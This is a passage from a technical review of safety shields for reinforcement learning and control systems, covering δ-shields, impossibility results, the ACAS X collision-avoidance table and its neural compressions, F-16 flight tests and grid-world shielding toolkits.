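Many shields for probabilistic models don't offer even a decaying guarantee. A δ-shield compares the risk of an action with the lowest risk achievable in the current state, assuming in both cases that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if the lowest risk is at least $\delta$ times the action's risk. With $\delta$ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

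Heck and colleagues use a small model to show how this goes wrong. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and then a crossing, where it fails with probability 10% whatever it does. At each junction it can take a safe road or a shortcut on which it fails with probability 10%. Its overall probability of failure must not exceed 20%.

Taking one shortcut gives a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2$ = 19%, which is acceptable, but taking both gives 27.1%, which isn't. The δ-shield allows both because the shortcut's risk at either junction is 19%, less than twice the lowest achievable risk of 10%, and its check at the second junction doesn't account for what the robot did at the first. With ten such junctions, the total risk could reach 69%.

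Choosing a better $\delta$ doesn't solve this in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\delta$ and every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the $\delta$-shield lets a controller continue after its choices have made it impossible to stay within the limit.

In one test, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. Without a shield, the agent failed with probability 47.9%. A variant of the δ-shield allowed all its actions, so the risk stayed at 47.9%, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. In a large drone-delivery task with a 20% limit, the same kind of shield lowered the risk from 91.2% to 13.9% and still allowed 91.5% of the agent's actions. To find out whether the shield lowers an agent's risk, a designer has to calculate the risk of the whole run, and the result holds only for that agent.

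### Why no shield can meet both demands

When no risk is allowed, the classical shield enforces the overall limit and never interferes with a controller that already respects it. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both.

Their example has five states and a limit of 50%. A coin toss sends a robot into room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain failure. Consider three controllers:

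- Controller A takes the dangerous door only in room 1, so it fails with probability 50%.
- Controller B takes the dangerous door only in room 2, so it also fails with probability 50%.
- Controller C takes the dangerous door in both rooms, so it always fails.

A and B respect the limit, so the shield must not interfere with them. It must allow the dangerous door in room 1 because A uses it there, and in room 2 because B does. But then it never stops C. Remembering the past doesn't help, because in room 1 the histories of A and C are identical. The two controllers differ only in what they would have done in room 2, which the robot never enters in that run.

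The argument works for other limits too. For a limit of 10%, suppose the robot fails immediately with probability 5%, finishes safely with probability 85% and faces the coin toss with probability 10%. A and B then fail with probability 10%, and C with probability 15%.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have behaved as safely as possible in every branch it didn't visit. It never interferes with a safe controller, but it lets C fail every time. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches, so it enforces the limit but blocks both dangerous doors. "Saturated" shields fall between the two. They enforce the limit and can't allow any more policies without breaking it. One saturated shield allows the dangerous door only in room 1, and another allows it only in room 2.

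They also describe a practical way to approach a saturated shield. The method starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits any blocked choices that would keep the risk within the limit even for the worst controller the shield would then allow. In the smaller drone-delivery task with a 20% risk limit, this shield allowed 53.8% of an agent's actions at a risk of 16%, while the classical shield allowed 20.7%.

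The shield must not make these additions during an episode. If it did, then in the example it would permit the dangerous door in room 1 or room 2 whenever the robot was in that room. Each addition would be safe by itself, but C would always fail.

### Declaring the risk in advance

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is both sound and optimal. The result does not contradict this theorem, because their agent also declares how it will divide its risk budget.

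In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it assigns a budget to each room, and the average must not exceed 0.5. Controller A declares 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, so the shield lets it take the dangerous door in room 1. Controller B declares the reverse. To always take both dangerous doors, controller C would have to declare 1 for each room, which the shield rejects because the average is 1.

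Heck's shields receive the run so far and the probabilities with which the controller picks its next action. They receive no information about the room that the robot didn't enter, which a declared budget supplies. The two theorems also concern different properties: Heck and colleagues ask whether the shield leaves every safe policy unchanged without any help from the controller, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ask whether, for every safe policy, some declaration lets the agent earn as much reward as that policy would.

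The robust shield's optimality guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an old controller that makes no declarations, and the designer has to choose how to divide the budget. Giving the whole budget to room 1, for example, produces the saturated shield that blocks the dangerous door in room 2. A learning agent can make declarations, but it has to make good ones to benefit from the theorem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the declarations in their tests.

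The approach began with *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which assumes that the relevant probabilities are known. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extended it to environments without a model. The agent attaches a risk value to each action, and a neural network estimates the lowest cost achievable after that action. In a small example, the best policy within an average cost limit of 0.5 takes a costly action half the time. A classical shield or a rule that limits the cost of each run would block that action. ProSh allows the policy because it limits the average cost. But its bound on the cost depends on the network's accuracy, so the designer needs a limit on the network's error to calculate the bound.

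### Which approximations cost safety?

An approximation keeps the shield sound if it can only add dangers to the model or overstate their probability, although the shield then blocks more actions. Merged models, wide intervals and Scarbro and Mangal's belief envelope are approximations of this kind. To calculate the envelope quickly, Scarbro and Mangal replace products of uncertain numbers with linear bounds, which can add beliefs but never remove one. They also let the error rates change from step to step within the intervals, although each simulated run used fixed rates.

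Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost when the shield relies on learned probabilities. The bound has separate terms for overestimated risks and for the difference between the learned model and the true one. As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, both errors reduce only the reward.

Even a cautious error can be harmful if it leaves the system with no acceptable action, as in the taxiing runs that got stuck. If the shield always has a safe fallback, such an error only makes the shield less permissive.

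If an approximation can leave out a danger, it costs safety. Examples are a short look-ahead, a few simulations per grid cell, and observed frequencies that the shield treats as exact. Scarbro and Mangal tested a cheaper version of their shield that tracks up to 500 sampled beliefs in place of the envelope, so it can miss the worst one. They also tested a version with a single best-guess belief. With random errors, and with each version at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures, the results were:

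| | Taxiing: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Full envelope | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% | 8% / 86% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |

The sampled version did almost as well as the envelope, but the soundness theorem doesn't apply to it.

A learned model can underestimate risk as well as overestimate it, so a shield that relies on one loses its safety guarantee unless the designer knows a limit on the model's error and adds a margin for it. Caution elsewhere in the design cannot replace that margin, because nobody knows whether it is enough to offset the error in states where the model underestimates risk.

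The approximations that sacrifice safety are often the ones that designers have enough computing power to run. Scarbro and Mangal could use the full envelope on their tasks with 16 and 50 states, but it took too much computation on those with 82 and 344. The sampled version ran on all four tasks.

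## How have these shields done on realistic systems?

The largest task that Scarbro and Mangal tried had 344 states, while the decision table of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, covers 648 billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing it to replace the system that airliners already carry. One version, ACAS Xa, tells a pilot to climb, descend or stop doing either, and another, ACAS Xu, is for uncrewed aircraft and can also order turns. Like a shield, ACAS X steps in only when the planned flight is dangerous, but it isn't quite a shield because it advises a pilot instead of overriding one.

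Its designers computed the table from an MDP. For each combination of positions, speeds and previous advice, the table holds a score for every possible advisory, and the system picks the one with the highest score. The scores penalise near collisions heavily and alerts lightly, because pilots wouldn't accept a system that interrupts them too often. This compromise means the advice may not be safe in every state.

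### Comparing the ACAS X table with a proof

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, first worked out when an advisory is safe without looking at the table. A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Suppose an intruder in level flight is at distance $r$ and height $h$ relative to the pilot's own aircraft, and the distance shrinks at speed $r_v$. The advisory is to climb at some minimum rate. Let $h_n(t)$ be the lowest height that a pilot who obeys could have reached after $t$ seconds. The advisory is safe if, at every time $t$,

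$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad \text{or} \quad h < h_n(t) - 100$$

Every other way of obeying takes the aircraft higher, so it is safe too.

For example, suppose the intruder is 10,000 ft away and closing at 500 ft/s, and the advisory is to climb at 25 ft/s or more. After 19 seconds, the horizontal distance is 500 ft. An aircraft that started in level flight and accelerated upwards at a quarter of $g$ has by then climbed 436 ft. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is less than 336 ft above the aircraft's starting height.

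Jeannin and colleagues proved such conditions in KeYmaera X with speeds, accelerations and the pilot's reaction time left as symbols, so the proofs don't have to be repeated for a new version of the table.

They then checked the advice in a development version of ACAS X against the proved conditions, using 480 processor cores for about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another available advisory met it. When each advisory had to be safe on its own, about 15 billion of the 196 billion states checked were counterexamples. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. A more lenient condition requires only that later advice could still prevent the near collision. Under this condition, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed pilot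 delay and acceleration. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory met the lenient condition.

In one counterexample to the strict condition, two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft/s, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at 33 ft/s. If neither pilot does anything, the pilot's aircraft passes about 560 ft above the intruder. The table advises the pilot to stop climbing. A pilot who did so at once would pass within about 30 ft of the intruder, unless later advice corrected the mistake. The ACAS X team had independently found this fault in simulations and was already working on it.

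These counts describe a version of ACAS X that predates its 2018 standards. They also overstate the danger, because the proved conditions are cautious and a state can fail them without leading to a near collision. But the check was too lenient in covering only the table's grid points and assuming perfect sensors, since ACAS X interpolates between grid points and has to work with noisy measurements. Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification.

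Later papers have followed up on these proofs. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter between aircraft as a game. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X model as a case study in rewriting formulas while proving that the changes preserve safety. The version of the safe region that is easiest to prove contains quantifiers such as "at every time". An aircraft's computer can't evaluate these quickly, so a usable system needs an equivalent version without them.

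### Neural networks in place of the table

To save memory, researchers compressed an early ACAS Xu table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. The developers of Reluplex and many later verifiers tested their tools on these networks. Ladner and colleagues still included them in the 2026 competition, with 186 verification questions and a 116-second limit for each. In the original work, some questions took days and others never finished. But each question concerns a single decision, such as whether a network outputs a turn command when an intruder approaches from straight ahead.

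Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole flights. Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision, so there are only finitely many inputs and a program can run the network on each. The program starts from the near collisions and works backwards:

1. It calculates exactly which states could have led to the current group of states one second earlier.
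2. It keeps those in which the networks would have given the required advice.
3. It repeats this until no states are left, or until it reaches two aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's range.

In the second case, it has found a flight that starts normally and ends in a near collision.

Bak and Tran made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and the program usually found a dangerous flight in less than a minute. The flights also ended in near collisions when Bak and Tran repeated them with the original networks and no rounding. In one flight, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

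Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that no near collision was possible. The proof holds for the networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft that relied on it would need to round its inputs the same way. It also checks the distance between the two aircraft only once per second. At 964 ft/s, just below the proved range, the original networks failed again.

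Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near collisions. When they started at different altitudes, it took about 21 million encounters to produce one. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the aircraft advised by the networks never exceeded 452 ft/s in a failure, but the backward search found a failure in which it flew at 882 ft/s.

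Two papers from 2026 avoid the networks' errors by reproducing the table's advice exactly. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, first compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where no manoeuvre was necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of states where the tables' advice was to turn. Overall accuracy stays high despite these errors because most states need no turn.

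Boniol and colleagues' replacement is a binary decision diagram, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and stores identical parts of the question tree only once. Each ACAS Xu state fits into 30 bits, so checking whether a given advisory applies takes at most 30 questions. There are five tables with about 90 million states each. The diagram for one of them needed 902,180 nodes at first and 483,638 after a program reordered the questions. They also verified that the diagrams assign exactly one advisory to every state.

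Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep the neural networks but add a list of corrections. They run the networks on every grid point and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the state isn't listed. They tested this on simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X.

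| | Turn advice | Climb and descend advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Grid points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and list | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Time per decision, without a graphics card | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

Both versions are small and fast enough for an aircraft, since a plain table for ACAS X needs at least 4 GiB and the system makes one decision per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the real ACAS Xu would need 1.2 billion grid points for each part, compared with 53,792 for each turn network in their simplified version, which is smaller partly because it fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s. Between grid points, the system uses the advice for the nearest one, which is not guaranteed to be right.

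Both methods remove the errors that compression adds, but they would reproduce any bad advice already in the table. Someone still has to compare the table with a proof, as Jeannin and colleagues did.

### A fighter jet and a fast drone

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a shield on a real aircraft, a modified F-16 fighter jet with a pilot on board. The shield continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees. Let $x_t$ be the predicted state after $t$ seconds of this manoeuvre, $h$ the distance from the nearest safety limit, and $h_b$ a function that is at least zero once the turn is complete. The safety margin is

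$$h_I = \min\big\{\, h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \leq t \leq T} h(x_t) \,\big\}$$

If it is at least zero, the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within its limits and finishes within $T$ seconds. This is the fallback idea of Hsu and colleagues, but the shield doesn't wait until the last moment and then take over. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

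With $\beta = 1$, the backup has a weight of 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at a margin of zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual push instead of a sudden loss of control. However, the shield also starts to interfere earlier than it has to.

A fast jet has to start turning well before it reaches a forbidden zone, even if it waits until the last possible moment. At 200 m/s and a bank angle of 60 degrees, a level turn has a radius of about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at the zone has to start turning at least that far away.

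The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. The shield enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, alone or in combination, while the pilot tried to break them. One scenario lasted ten minutes and included several such attempts. The aircraft stayed between its 18,700 ft floor and 22,700 ft ceiling in the altitude test, and it never crossed a forbidden boundary. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control.

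The reported success rate was 100%, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The shield limited only the g-force it commanded, using a simple model of how the aircraft responds, and the real, more complicated response overshot. An extra margin would fix this particular error, but the model also treats the aircraft as a point and omits wind and airspeed. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. The safety proof applies to this model, which has eight state variables. Fourteen successes also can't establish a low failure rate. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, a true failure rate of 19% would be compatible with them at 95% confidence.

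Singletary and colleagues also describe earlier outdoor tests of the same method on a four-rotor drone, whose model has 13 state variables. The drone stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall.

A correct design can still fail if the onboard software doesn't match it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks that the compiled code of a safety monitor does what its specification requires. The case studies include monitors from experimental flights and an algorithm that detects when a drone gets too close to other aircraft. A monitor detects problems but doesn't correct them, so a shield's fallback also needs this kind of check.

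Ishii's 163 routes for Autoware and Hu's encounters with a pedestrian or Segway rider were both simulated, and a program controlled the other road users. Recorded traffic contains real human movements, but the recorded people can't react when a shield makes the car brake or swerve, so neither simulation nor recorded traffic can fully replace driving among people.

### Grid worlds and simulated robots

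Most published tests of shields use much simpler environments. The toolkit that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 makes such tests easy to run. Its library TempestPy computes a shield and connects it to standard reinforcement learning software. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, supplies grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving opponents. It also generates the model TempestPy needs, so users don't have to learn a modelling language.

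Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the toolkit on two grid worlds, with five training runs for each version of the agent. In one grid world, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, and each step there has a 10% chance of pushing it sideways. They tried shields that allow an action if its risk is at most 1% or 0.1%. With either shield, the agent learned quickly and fell into the lava only a few times. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. These shields judge each action separately, so small risks can add up over a run, as they do for the δ-shields that Heck and colleagues criticise.

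In the other grid world, an opponent patrols a fixed route and tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes the opponent could make any move at any time, and it allows no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and was caught more and more often.

The shield's model matches the grid world exactly because MiniGridSafe generates both from the same description. This is convenient for comparing learning algorithms, but it means the tests can't include the kind of error that made the F-16 exceed its g-force limit. For any other environment, the user must write the model and a function that translates observations into the model's states, and a mistake in either can make the shield unsafe. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models. Könighofer and colleagues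 say the most advanced shielding methods can handle at most billions of states, and they expect that real applications may need far more.

Simulated robots have continuous states and more complicated physics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested a shield on ten such tasks, including balancing a pole and steering around obstacles. The shield learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. Before each action, it predicts where the system could go if a backup controller took over afterwards, with a margin for uncertainty. It allows the action only if the whole predicted region is safe and ends in a set of states where the backup controller can keep the system forever. The designer has to supply the backup controller and this set.

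The calculation replaces the random simulations in the shield of Bastani and colleagues. For a risk of one in 100,000 per step at 99% confidence, that shield would need about 460,000 simulations before every action. (Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000, but their formula yields ten times as many.)

By the end of training, the new shield prevented every violation in all ten tasks, averaged over five runs each. Some violations still occurred earlier in training, while the learned model was inaccurate. The shield sometimes lowered the agent's score considerably. In a task that rewarded a cart for reaching a target speed without letting its pole fall, the shielded agent scored 31. Two agents that learned from penalties scored 152 and 171, but broke the safety rule in 2% and 19% of cases, respectively.

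The largest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The robot never fell, which is a perfect result if only violations are counted, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The set of states from which recovery was certain was too small to let the learned policy act.

### Which tests left the assumed settings?

A test that stays within a proof's assumptions can reveal programming errors and show how much the shield reduces performance, but it can't reveal a wrong assumption. That requires testing under conditions that the designer didn't build into the shield, and few tests include them.

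Five of the tests in the table below ran a shield in conditions that differed from those it was built for, and three of them exposed weaknesses. Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter failed on stiffer bags, several filters in Cao and Bansal's tests became less effective when movements were sudden or images arrived late, and the F-16 differed enough from its model that it slightly exceeded one limit. The shields on Kwon and colleagues' altered robots and FEARL's real robot coped better with the change.

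None of these five tests has a proof that covers the new conditions. The tests with the strongest guarantees, such as those of the train and the robot among fixed obstacles, ran in simulations built to satisfy the assumptions.

| Test | State variables | Settings varied | Where | Kind of guarantee | Beyond the assumed settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, Feng and colleagues | 2 | Slope of the track, sensor noise | Simulation | Every track that fits the assumptions, within a risk budget | No |
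| ACAS X table, Jeannin and colleagues | 6, plus previous advice | Pilot delay and acceleration | Check of the real table | Proved safe regions, compared with the table at grid points | No |
| ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran | 8 | Speeds and courses of two aircraft | Simulation | Proof for fast aircraft with rounded inputs | No |
| Networks with a list of mistakes, Christensen and colleagues | 3 or 4 per network | None | Check of every grid point | Same advice as the table at grid points | No |
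| F-16, Singletary and colleagues | 8 | Limits on g-force, altitude and position | Hardware | Proof for a simplified aircraft | Yes, real flight dynamics |
| Robot among new obstacles, Corsi and colleagues | 3 | Obstacle layout | Simulation | Every layout of fixed obstacles | No |
| Drone race, Smith and colleagues | 12 | Starting positions and speeds | Simulation | Most starting states | No |
| Car and pedestrian or rider, Hu | 18, including beliefs | The other person's type and destination | Simulation | Most encounters with one simulated opponent | No |
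| Altered robots, Kwon and colleagues | Simulated sensor readings | Gravity, damping, mass, inertia, friction | Simulation | Long-run average | Yes, values outside the training range |
| FEARL, Corsi, Kim and Fox | 11 distances, plus context | Move from simulation to a real room | Hardware | Listed rules hold in most of the certified region | Yes, a real robot |
| Bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues | Camera images | Colour and stiffness of the bag | Hardware | None | Yes, stiffer bags |
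| Tomato throwing, Cao and Bansal | Camera images | Sudden movements, late images | Hardware, replayed commands | Limit on the share of large prediction errors | Yes, both changes |
| AnySafe, Agrawal and colleagues | Camera images | Situation to avoid | Simulation and hardware | Average error of the similarity measure | No |
| Gaussian process shield, Goodall and Belardinelli | Up to 11 | None within a task | Simulation | High probability once the model is accurate | No |
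| MiniGridSafe, Pranger and Könighofer | Grid positions | None within a task | Simulation | Risk limit for each action | No |
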